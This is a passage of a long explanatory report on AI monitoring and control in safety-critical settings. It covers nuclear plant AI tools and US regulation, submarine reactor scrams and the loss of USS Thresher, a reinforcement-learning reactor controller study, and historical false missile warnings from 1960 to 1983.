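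Engineers nonetheless try to avoid needless trips, partly because the plant loses income while it is shut down. Every trip also changes temperatures and pressures quickly and leaves the plant dependent on pumps and valves to remove the remaining heat. One of those valves failed at Three Mile Island. A system that tripped the reactor at the slightest doubt would create more chances for such a failure.

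The sums are different for an AI model that only advises. A false alarm from a pump monitor costs an inspection or, at worst, an unnecessary repair. The number of monitors matters, however. If a plant watches 1,000 components and each monitor raises one false alarm a year, the staff get almost three a day, and they may begin to skim them. (A later section takes up how well people check such output.)

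If the model misses a fault, the plant should be no worse off than it would be without the model, because the fixed limits and routine inspections are still in place. But once the owner cuts inspections because of the model's results, a missed fault can leave the plant worse off, since the plant now depends on a tool that staff still describe as advisory.

### What plants use today

The AI tool that has spread fastest through American nuclear plants searches documents. In August 2026, the California company Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, to North American plants that belong to three industry bodies (Atomic Canyon, 2026). Staff ask a question in plain language and get an answer that cites the underlying records. They can also search reports of past events across the industry by meaning as well as by keyword. Operators were offered AI for use at nearly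 all of the 94 US reactors this year and accepted it at most of them, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim was to help workers do more and never to replace them.

Some plants have gone further and connected AI to their own files. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes a related product that can draw on a plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed it in 2024, and it was reportedly the first generative AI system to run on site at a US nuclear plant.

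Document search can affect how staff respond to an alarm, even though it doesn't control the reactor. An engineer puzzled by a reading might ask the assistant whether other plants have seen the same thing. If it returns a case in which the cause was a bad gauge, the engineer may be too quick to assume the same cause. Citations make it easier to check the earlier case. Atomic Canyon aimed to pilot a troubleshooting function for NIVA by the end of 2026, which would involve the assistant more directly in diagnosing faults.

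Maintenance is another early use. Inspectors look for cracks where tubes pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, and analysts review the results in shifts around the clock. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) told the EPRI Journal (2025) that it matters whether analysts are at the start or the end of a shift, because nobody can concentrate on such data for hours. A model that marked suspicious signals would not tire, though a person would still have to judge them. At some utilities' monitoring centres, statistical software predicts the readings of pumps and turbines, and engineers review the deviations. Halldale reports in *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* that two companies are adding AI to the simulators on which operators practise.

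All of this is decision support. Letting a trained model run a commercial reactor is still a research project.

### Proposals to let AI run the plant

The strongest pressure to automate comes from small modular reactors, which companies plan to build in factories and install in groups. In some designs, three operators in one control room would oversee four to twelve reactors. Kim and Kim point out that operators of the APR1400, a large Korean reactor, already have more than 80 procedures for abnormal situations and must pick the right one from the pattern of alarms. Fewer people watching more reactors would have less time to make that choice.

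Their own system tries to restore whatever function has degraded, without first diagnosing the fault. A steam generator, for example, should receive as much water as leaves it as steam, and a difference of more than 3% counts as a deviation. One AI agent sets targets for five others, which start pumps or open and close valves, some in steps of 2%. The agents learned by trial and error over about 230,000 training steps on ten copies of a reactor simulator. The training covered two faults, whose severity varied at random. When a feedwater pump weakened, an agent started a pump and the flow moved back towards normal. When a heat-exchanger tube broke, an agent opened a bypass valve and the flow began to steady.

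This result is much more preliminary than the NRC's pump study. Kim and Kim call it a qualitative proof of concept and give no success rate or false-alarm rate. Only six of the 22 agents in their design were active, and those six covered one part of the plant.

Acting without a diagnosis has an advantage, because the system can't pick the wrong procedure. But it depends even more on accurate readings, and neither test fault involved a bad sensor. If a flow gauge wrongly read low, an agent might start a pump the plant didn't need, with no person in between to question the reading. At Three Mile Island, a controller whose only task was to hold the pressuriser's level steady would have cut the cooling water, just as the operators did. Kim and Kim plan to study filters that block physically inadmissible actions, but such a filter would not necessarily have helped there, since reducing the flow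 of water is often the right action.

Microreactors, which would supply remote sites with a few megawatts, have the strongest financial reason to cut staff, because a full shift of operators could cost more than such a small plant can earn. The Breakthrough Institute argues in *Part 53* that staffing rules written for large plants can become a main cost for small or more autonomous ones. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, so it has a stake in the answer, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less clear whether AI is the way to reduce staffing, because a very small reactor may be able to cool itself after a shutdown without pumps, and a simple automatic system might then be enough.

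### Who may operate a reactor

For existing American plants, the main rule is section 50.54 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. It bars a plant's owner from letting anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator manipulate the controls. It also sets minimum numbers of both for each shift and requires one of them to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. The regulations define controls narrowly, as equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink.

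The rule does not prevent a plant from using a model to monitor pumps or search documents, because such a model does not operate the controls. The rule's wording does not settle whether a model may move control rods. It restricts which people may handle the controls, and plants have long had conventional automatic systems that adjust those controls within fixed bounds. An owner could argue that an AI controller is another such system. The regulator could reply that a trained model makes choices that the rule reserves for a licensed person.

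Owners of new reactors can now choose to follow Part 53, an alternative set of rules that the NRC finalised in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 allows smaller crews where the design justifies them and lets people carry out some operating duties from another site, according to the NRC's *Part 53* page.

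The largest change concerns "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as plants that can meet the safety criteria for accidents without relying on any human action. Their operators work under a general licence, which takes effect without an application to the commission, instead of the individual licences that operators at other plants need. People still run these plants, but if an AI model misled them, the physical design would have to be enough to prevent an accident.

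Part 53 also lets a plant change its output automatically to follow demand from the grid. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* requires that an operator, an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits, or "an automated control system" be able to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it could be unsafe. Any one of the three is enough, so a plant may have no human in the loop for this task. The section does not distinguish control systems with fixed rules from those that learned their behaviour from data. If an emergency calls for a departure from the licence conditions, a person must still approve it first, either a senior operator or a generally licensed operator.

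Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion, which affects how an owner would justify an AI system. Under that criterion, which is part of the older rules, the loss of any one component must not disable a safety function. This is one reason why plants have several channels. According to the NRC, risk evaluations, performance monitoring and defence in depth (several independent barriers) replace the criterion. That approach suits pumps, because engineers know their failure rates, but it suits AI badly if, as the regulators wrote in 2024, nobody can calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. An owner could assume that the AI always fails and show that the plant remains safe, but could not then claim credit for any safety improvement from the AI.

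### What regulators have said about AI

NIVA and the pump detector belong at the lower end of the NRC's scale of AI autonomy, where people make the decisions, and Kim and Kim's controller belongs at the upper end. In their joint paper, the three regulators combine this scale with how much harm a failure could do, which gives four regions.

| | People decide with AI's help | AI decides, with little or no supervision |
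|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region 1, such as document search | Region 2, such as automatic scheduling of minor maintenance |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

The examples for the first two regions are illustrative. In region 3, people have time to verify an output before anyone acts on it, and the regulators want a robust process for verifying it. In region 4, people may not have time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't. For some uses, the regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify because of the consequences of failure.

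Much of the regulators' advice is conventional engineering. Designers should choose the simplest technology that does the job, which may not be AI. Ordinary control circuits can limit an AI system to safe commands. For example, a controller might be able to adjust power by 1% but have no electrical means of adjusting it by 10%. The regulators also warn that a fault in one AI system could affect every plant that uses it.

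The joint paper states that it is neither requirements nor guidance, so it is not binding, and if one of the three countries accepts an AI system, the other two need not. The NRC separately reviewed its own regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps to fill. This is compatible with the joint paper's more cautious finding that existing standards for AI do not give enough assurance where the consequences are serious. The NRC's rules require an owner to prove that a system is safe, and the missing standards would explain how to do that for AI.

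European regulators have reported the same gap. A research report for Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM (2025), found an evident lack of guidance on which AI methods and data suit which nuclear applications. The UK's regulator had little established good practice to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

### The RegLab exercise

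The most direct test of how regulators would treat AI monitoring came from RegLab, a project of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries. In RegLab, regulators, plant owners and developers work through an invented case together before anyone has to decide a real one. The first round considered an AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's data in real time. About 30 people attended one of its workshops in Toronto in October 2025, according to the OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, and the project published its conclusions in 2026.

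The participants saw benefits, including earlier detection of faults, wider safety margins and lower costs. They also concluded that explainability, the ability to show how a model reached its output, is necessary but not sufficient where the safety stakes are high. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, defence in depth must remain the foundation.

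A model's explanation for an alarm might be that a seal pressure fell while the pump's flow stayed constant. This helps the operator know what to check, but it doesn't establish that the pressure gauge was right, how often the model is wrong, or what the model would do in conditions absent from its training data. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have explained why they thought the valve was shut, but it was open.

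The participants therefore looked for checks outside the model. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes hybrid designs, in which fixed rules or a physics model must confirm the AI's output, and strict limits that stop a model from running outside its training conditions. Such a limit would handle some distribution shift, since a detector trained at full power could switch off at half power. But it would also leave the plant without the detector during start-ups and disturbances, when operators might want it most.

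The hardest case the participants discussed was using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. A deviation the model missed would then be a bigger worry than a false alarm, because the operators would have less time to notice it before the reactor tripped or something broke. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use.

### What the rules leave open

Neither the joint paper nor the published accounts of RegLab propose a maximum false-alarm rate for AI monitors or a minimum period of testing on real plant data. An owner and a regulator would have to agree on both case by case. The project has recommended working groups on standards for testing AI and on the practical limits of its use.

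It is also unresolved whether retraining a model should require the NRC's prior approval. A US plant can make many equipment changes without that approval if they stay within set limits. Engineers can easily judge whether a replacement valve stays within them, but a retrained model is harder to judge because its behavior may change in unintended ways. The trilateral paper warns that earlier checks of a model's performance can quickly become outdated. If every retraining needed a full review, owners might delay it and accept more false alarms.

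Responsibility becomes harder to assign as software does more of the filtering. If a model filters out a real fault, the operators have broken no rule about the controls. The blame could lie with the developer, the engineer who set the threshold or the manager who cut the inspections. According to Nuclear News, the RegLab participants worried that if regulators could see a plant's data in real time, people might begin to hold the regulators partly responsible for what they failed to notice.

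An attacker who tampered with training data or live readings could cause false alarms or hide a real fault. The three regulators think AI probably gives attackers more ways in than conventional software does. Keeping the protection system separate from the AI limits what such an attack could do. RegLab's later rounds, planned for 2026 and 2027, include one on AI and cyber security (OECD NEA, 2025).

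## Submarine reactors: when a needless shutdown is itself dangerous

A needless reactor shutdown may cause a submerged submarine to start sinking, whereas at a power plant the grid supplies the missing electricity and the operators can take their time over the restart. Leaks and water pressure compressing the hull can make a submarine slightly heavier than the water it displaces. It then stays up by moving, with its hull and control surfaces angled to give lift, as an aircraft does. If the reactor shuts down and the propeller stops, the submarine loses this lift. The crew can blow compressed air into the ballast tanks to push out seawater, but this works less well at greater depth.

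Navies rarely publish how often their reactors scram, but *The Safe Operation of Nuclear Submarines* (Jacobsen, Meadows and Palmer, 1979), written by three Royal Navy officers, gives figures for British submarines. An operating submarine had a scram about every 22 weeks, including those that operators caused by mistake or on purpose, and recovering propulsion took minutes on average. Spurious scrams, in which the protection system itself malfunctioned, happened only once in three or more years of reactor operation.

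Three years is about 26,000 hours. If a boat spent one hour in a position where losing propulsion would sink it, the chance of a spurious scram in that hour would be about 1 in 26,000, assuming the danger and the scram were unrelated. Jacobsen and colleagues explain why the two are often related. A captain who orders full power to escape a collision or an uncontrolled dive may briefly push readings past their limits, and a collision can jolt the instruments or cut their electricity. If such conditions made a spurious scram 100 times more likely (an illustrative figure), the chance would be 1 in 260.

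### Switching off the protection

The Royal Navy addressed this with a "battle short" switch, which overrides the automatic protection and leaves the operators to protect the reactor. Procedures called for it when the boat was in danger of sinking and needed propulsion to survive, because a spurious scram "could be fatal to survival". A captain close to an enemy was also likely to use it. The switch did not work in harbour, where a reactor accident would threaten the public. Under the cost rule for alarms, a captain who uses the switch has judged a needless scram so dangerous that no automatic reading can justify one.

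Whatever endangers the boat may also endanger the reactor, which would then need fast automatic protection more than ever. Jacobsen and colleagues report that submariners and the reactor-safety authorities largely rejected this objection. It has some merit, though, because a collision that jolts a gauge can also break a pipe, and with the switch on, an operator has to notice the break and act. The officers trusted training, which included at least 18 hours a year in a simulator for each operator.

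Even routine tests of the protection system carry some risk. To test a channel, the crew trips it deliberately, so a system that normally needs signals from two channels out of three will then scram if either of the other two sends a signal. With the illustrative error rates used earlier for power plants, this raises the chance of a needless scram from 0.03% to 2%. Captains therefore tended to schedule the tests for the early hours of the morning, at low power and a fixed depth.

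An AI model that could tell a jolted gauge from a real fault would help most during a collision or a crash manoeuvre, but developers would have the least training data for those conditions.

### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, just after nine months in a shipyard, the American attack submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-dive test off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that the engine room had probably flooded through an opening two to five inches wide and that an electrical fault had then shut down the reactor automatically. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017) gives the likely sequence: a pipe joint failed, the leak damaged an electrical panel, and the reactor shut down, leaving the boat with only battery power.

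The procedure after a scram made things worse by requiring the crew to shut off steam to the engine room, which stopped both the main engines and the turbines that generated most of the electricity. The reactor was still giving off decay heat, and Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, testified that the heat left in the plant could have made enough steam to drive the boat to the surface. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Rickover had approved a procedure for using this heat on one missile submarine, USS George Washington, but not on Thresher.

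The crew also tried to blow the ballast tanks. When the court had the air system tested on a sister boat, ice blocked it within 30 seconds, according to Martin, a retired Navy captain who piloted a submersible in the search for the wreck. The court estimated that the boat passed its crush depth about six minutes after the reactor shut down, so even a restart that took only minutes could have come too late. Within weeks, the Navy changed its emergency procedures so that some steam valves could stay open.

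Bruce Rule, the acoustics specialist who analysed the Navy's underwater recordings for the court, disputes that flooding came first. In a letter on NavSource, he argues that an electrical bus (a main distribution line) failed after two minutes of unstable frequency, which stopped the main coolant pumps and set off the scram, and that the boat sank without any earlier flooding. He expected a major flood at that depth to make a loud resonant noise, but found no such noise in the recordings. A volunteer team writing for the U.S. Naval Institute also considers major flooding unlikely. It estimates that the boat was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet, probably from smaller leaks and a failure to pump out enough water.

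The evidence on this question is incomplete. The chart that Rule showed the court is missing, and the Navy released a different one in its place. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the recordings show that the pumps stopped but not why. Unstable electricity could have stopped them, or the reactor could have scrammed first. The court warned that conjecture might come to be accepted as fact.

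If the pumps stopped first, the reactor really had lost its forced cooling, and the scram was not a false alarm. Thresher is better evidence of how dangerous a shutdown can be at depth, whether or not the alarm behind it is true. It also suggests that better detection may not be the best remedy. The crew was running the coolant pumps at fast speed, which needed power from the steam-driven generators. At slow speed the pumps could have run on the battery, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the reactor might have stayed on.

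### Keeping some power after a pump fails

A crew would be better off if it could respond to a failed pump by reducing power instead of losing all of it. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, a 2026 conference paper by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, tests whether AI could help with this. Four of the researchers work at the University of Sheffield and one at Rolls-Royce, which makes the Royal Navy's submarine reactors.

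Water can circulate through a reactor without a pump because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. This natural circulation carries away less heat than pumped flow, so it would support only limited operation. It also changes as the boat tilts, in ways that engineers find hard to model with equations. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the highest score.

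Their simulated cooling loop has two halves, called legs. Each leg has a heat exchanger to remove heat, a single temperature sensor, and four heaters that stand in for the reactor's power. The heaters can only be on or off, which gives 256 possible combinations. At each step the controller receives seven numbers, namely the tilt and the three latest temperatures from each leg, and chooses a combination. Its score for the step is

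n, if the temperature is below the limit

n − c, if the temperature is at or above the limit

Here n is the number of heaters that are on and c is a fixed penalty. The controller gets more reward for producing more heat, until it overheats the loop. Choosing c is much like setting an alarm threshold. If c is too small, overheating can increase the controller's reward, and if c is very large, the controller may give up power that the boat needs.

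In the tests, the trained controller kept the temperature below the limit from both cold and overheated starts. It switched off some heaters when the researchers tilted the loop by 35 degrees, and more when they then weakened a heat exchanger.

The researchers also tested what happens when the temperature readings are wrong. They trained one controller with errors of up to 1 kelvin (the same size as 1 degree Celsius), calculated to leave it least certain of what to do rather than chosen at random. Once the initial transient had passed, this controller still kept the temperature within the limit with errors of 4 kelvin, but not with larger ones. A controller trained without such errors got worse more quickly as the errors grew. The 4-kelvin result is encouraging but excludes the transient, and on a real submarine even briefly exceeding the limit could trigger a reactor shutdown.

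A neural network's choices are hard to inspect, so the researchers trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the temperatures, to imitate them. Using 6,000 examples, the tree reproduced up to 97% of the network's choices. The researchers say it cannot be used to control the system because it uses only two of the seven inputs, so it serves only as an explanation. Even at 97% agreement, it would differ from the network about 18 times in a run of 600 steps, and the average does not show whether those differences occur when the loop is close to overheating.

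The tree showed that the network behaves strangely in one case, turning on all the heaters if one leg is much hotter than the other. The researchers consider this arguably harmless because the physics of the loop prevents such a large difference. But a broken sensor could falsely report one, and the controller might then add heat. The study's tests of small errors do not cover complete sensor failure.

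The system in the study is very different from a real reactor. Nuclear fuel continues to give off decay heat after a shutdown, unlike a heater that has been switched off. One of the temperature limits in the study was 338 kelvin (65°C), while the coolant in a pressurised water reactor is typically at about 300°C. The researchers never ran the controller on physical equipment, and they compared it with other versions of itself, not with a conventional controller.

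The study also assumes the pump has failed, so the controller never has to tell real alarms from false ones. The controller could still make false alarms less harmful. If a pump alarm led to reduced power instead of a scram, a false alarm would slow the boat somewhat, and the crew could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

### AI projects in the US Navy

In the research project closest to reactor alarms, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute is working with the Naval Nuclear Laboratory on models that would detect anomalies before they lead to unexpected shutdowns or serious safety failures. The university says the work will also produce new operator displays meant to "promote trust" in machine learning, but its account includes no test results. Without a false-alarm rate, operators can't know how much to trust the models.

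In a second project, now in laboratory trials, Navy engineers in Philadelphia are testing models on vibration data from submarine air compressors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSWCPD Tests AI/ML Models to Predict Submarine Compressor Failures* (2026). The compressors are outside the reactor plant, but they supply the high-pressure air a boat needs to blow its ballast tanks if it loses propulsion. The engineers deliberately introduced air leaks, blocked inlets and cooling problems, and the models learned to recognise these common faults from a small set of indicators. The engineers have not yet tested the models in operational conditions, where other machinery, changes of depth and ordinary wear could alter the vibrations. Predicting a compressor's remaining life will require much more data.

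The third idea is only a proposal. *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance*, by Greenbaum and Freschi, two Navy lieutenants who led reactor divisions on aircraft carriers, recommends that ships carry a small language model that needs no outside connection. A sailor with a noisy coolant pump would describe the symptoms, and the model would search the ship's manuals, maintenance logs and reports of similar failures on sister ships. It would draft a repair procedure and show its references alongside. The lieutenants want the model to remain advisory, under a human-in-the-loop certification scheme.

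They also claim that a model which looks up its answers in approved documents would avoid hallucination, meaning confident but false output. This claim is too strong, because such a model can still retrieve the wrong page or misread what it retrieves. A wrong diagnosis, like a false alarm, could lead a crew to take a healthy pump out of service.

### A small crew on its own

British fleet submarines of the 1970s carried about 111 people on average. Jacobsen and colleagues describe propulsion staff who often worked 12 to 16 hours a day, with eight hours on watch and the rest spent on maintenance, drills and paperwork. Some engine rooms reached 100°F with humidity close to 100%. Software that finds a fault quickly could greatly help tired people in these conditions, but they would have little time to investigate its mistakes.

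A submarine with as many AI monitors as the power plant imagined earlier, and the same false-alarm rate, would have about 250 false alarms on a 90-day patrol. If each took an hour to check, the crew members running the reactor would have about 250 hours of extra work.

A power plant's operators can call in the manufacturer or ask for a new version of the model. A submarine on patrol may stay silent for long periods to avoid detection, and the Naval Supply Systems Command says food is the main limit on how long it can stay submerged. Greenbaum and Freschi suggest updating their model's documents monthly, except under the strictest radio silence. If a newly repaired pump behaved differently and kept setting off an anomaly detector, a submerged crew might have to either put up with the alarms or risk missing a real fault by raising the threshold or turning the detector off.

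### Who oversees naval reactors

In the United States, Naval Reactors has total responsibility by law for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, from research and design to operation and disposal, including safety and the selection and training of crews (Naval Reactors, 2025). It would therefore clearly be accountable if an AI monitor failed. Unlike a power company, the Navy also does not need a licence from a separate civil regulator before it installs such a monitor.

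Britain splits oversight of its nuclear submarines between a military and a civil regulator. The law exempts a reactor in "a means of transport" from civil licensing, so the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, covers submarine reactors throughout their lives, including at sea. The civil regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, oversees the licensed sites where companies build and maintain the submarines, but under its *Letter of Understanding* (2026) it does not seek to influence the reactor's design. According to the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, the ministry's policy is that safety should be at least as good as civil law requires.

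The UK government intends to merge the two regulators. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) set autumn 2026 for the first changes and the end of 2028 for completion. A merger could bring the civil regulator's work on AI closer to naval reactors. S&P Global reported in June that the civil regulator's chief inspector had said the regulator recognises the potential benefits.

Outsiders have little information with which to judge either system. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *DNSR Annual Report 2013 14*, which is public, acknowledged the difficulty of finding enough qualified staff. The ministry now withholds the annual reports, telling Parliament that publication would harm national security, according to Parallel Parliament. Some material still appears, such as the regulator's *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report* (2026), which concerns a test site on land.

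Some of this secrecy is justified because details of a reactor's noise, power or weak points could help an enemy find or disable a boat. But it also hides how often today's reactors scram, how many of those scrams are needless, and how long crews take to recover, which an independent expert would need to know to assess an AI monitor. The British figures from 1979 are too old to describe current boats. The Navy began releasing files from the Thresher inquiry in 2020, 57 years after the sinking, and only after a lawsuit. Britain's merger plan keeps a "firewall" around critical national security, so a single regulator would not necessarily publish more.

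## Missile warning: what caused the recorded false alarms

The United States has disclosed far more about its false missile warnings than any navy has about its reactors, mainly because Congress investigated a series of false alarms from 1979 and 1980. Declassified papers have since corrected parts of the public account. The evidence on the best-known Soviet and Russian alarms, from 1983 and 1995, is weaker and comes mostly from interviews and press reports.

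### How many alarms there were

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the results of an inquiry by two US senators. It distinguishes routine conferences of the warning staff from conferences on a possible threat to North America. Staff hold a routine conference when, for example, a sensor picks up a harmless source of heat or engineers change a sensor's position.

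| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Over the 18 months, staff held almost seven routine conferences a day and one on a possible threat about every four days. They escalated four alarms further, bringing in senior officers. Staff had never held a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. The NORAD series that researchers used to estimate the risk of war covers only conferences on a possible threat.

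Marsh pointed out in a thesis that not every missile display conference is a false alarm. Counts of these conferences also leave out errors by computers and communications equipment. NORAD spokesmen thought these errors happened two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980.

The number of serious alarms is uncertain. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five threat assessment conferences in the same period because it includes one on 6 June 1980.

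### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, days after a new American radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. The radar measured distance by timing echoes. An echo from an object at the limit of its range, 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so its equipment could wrongly match the moon's echo to a recent pulse and calculate a distance of thousands of miles instead of 240,000.

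According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, NORAD's staff doubted the alarm because the computer predicted no points of impact. The object also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, about half the duration of a missile's entire flight. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false. Neither account mentions forces being put on alert.

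Popular versions are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* says bombers were ready on the runways. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the radar reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD commander called off the alert on learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev was there, and someone may well have pointed it out, but neither official account gives it as the reason.

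The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had considered the moon. To save money, the Air Force had also opened the site without a tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. Engineers soon filtered out the moon's echoes, but passing vehicles, test equipment and orbiting satellites then set off more false alarms. The engineers dealt with each cause only after it had triggered an alarm.

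### Test data in the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

NORAD was using a simulated attack to test software on its warning computers, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live display. The documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) do not support the usual explanation, repeated in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, that someone put a training tape into the wrong computer. Nobody managed to reproduce the failure, and four months later NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not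 get the money. After it, NORAD got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO.

Officers checked the display against the raw satellite data and the radars, and neither showed a launch. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data were on the screens for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident there was no attack.

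By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". A New York Times report cited in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions only a low-level alert at missile bases.

The best-known anecdote about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, wrote that Colonel William Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and withdrew the warning a minute before Brzezinski was going to call President Carter. Some of these details better fit a false alarm of June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom listened to the conference call during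 that alarm, and a chip had caused it by writing the digit 2 in place of zeros. However, the figure of 250 does not fit the 1980 alarm, and Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". On 14 March 1980 Hartinger assured the Air Force that NORAD had put stringent safeguards in place to prevent a repeat. The week before, test data had twice entered the warning system as real, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). NORAD recognised the error immediately at least once.

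### A faulty chip, 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack.

The fault was in a multiplexer, the device that assembled NORAD's messages to the other command posts. The satellites, the radars and the computer that analysed their data were all working. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200, and NORAD could not see what it was sending.

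Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different data. Strategic Air Command could check quickly because its own lines from the satellites and the submarine-warning radar bypassed NORAD.

Its duty officer had nonetheless sent bomber crews to start their engines, because instructions then required this at any indication of an attack. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared to leave, as was standard procedure for such a conference, and took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

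The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that the same multiplexer had already produced a six-second false warning on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers added a program to recognise the error if it recurred. When it did, on 6 June, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the new program did not immediately identify it. Bomber crews started their engines again. The department's *False Alerts* (1980) records that NORAD's computer then stopped being the main source of warning for the other command posts.

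The design of the message mattered just as much as the chip, which has become the standard explanation. A line check that looked nothing like an attack warning could have contained the same wrong digits without alarming anyone. NORAD changed the format and added a display of its outgoing messages. It also added an error check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

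### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight that had reflected off high clouds and reached a satellite's infrared sensor at an unusual angle.

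Petrov doubted the report partly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new, and the ground radars showed no missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain, and as far as is publicly known, the response went no further.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it. He had no authority to launch missiles, although many retellings say he refused to launch them. Soviet leaders would have decided how to respond. They might also have waited for the radars, but they were unusually ready to believe in an attack. Yuri Andropov, who led the country in 1983, had told the KGB when he was its chairman that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (speech published by the National Security Archive, 2018).

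### Real objects: two American alarms and a Norwegian rocket

Sometimes the sensors detect a real object, but people or software misidentify it. On 3 October 1979, an American coastal radar detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a report of a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning, an experience he called "chilling", and he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

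Real missiles also caused the alarm on 15 March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included four launches. Early in a flight, the warning system can only estimate a fan-shaped area in which a missile might land. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area for one of the four missiles took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Staff called a threat assessment conference but, as far as the Senate inquiry shows, went no further.

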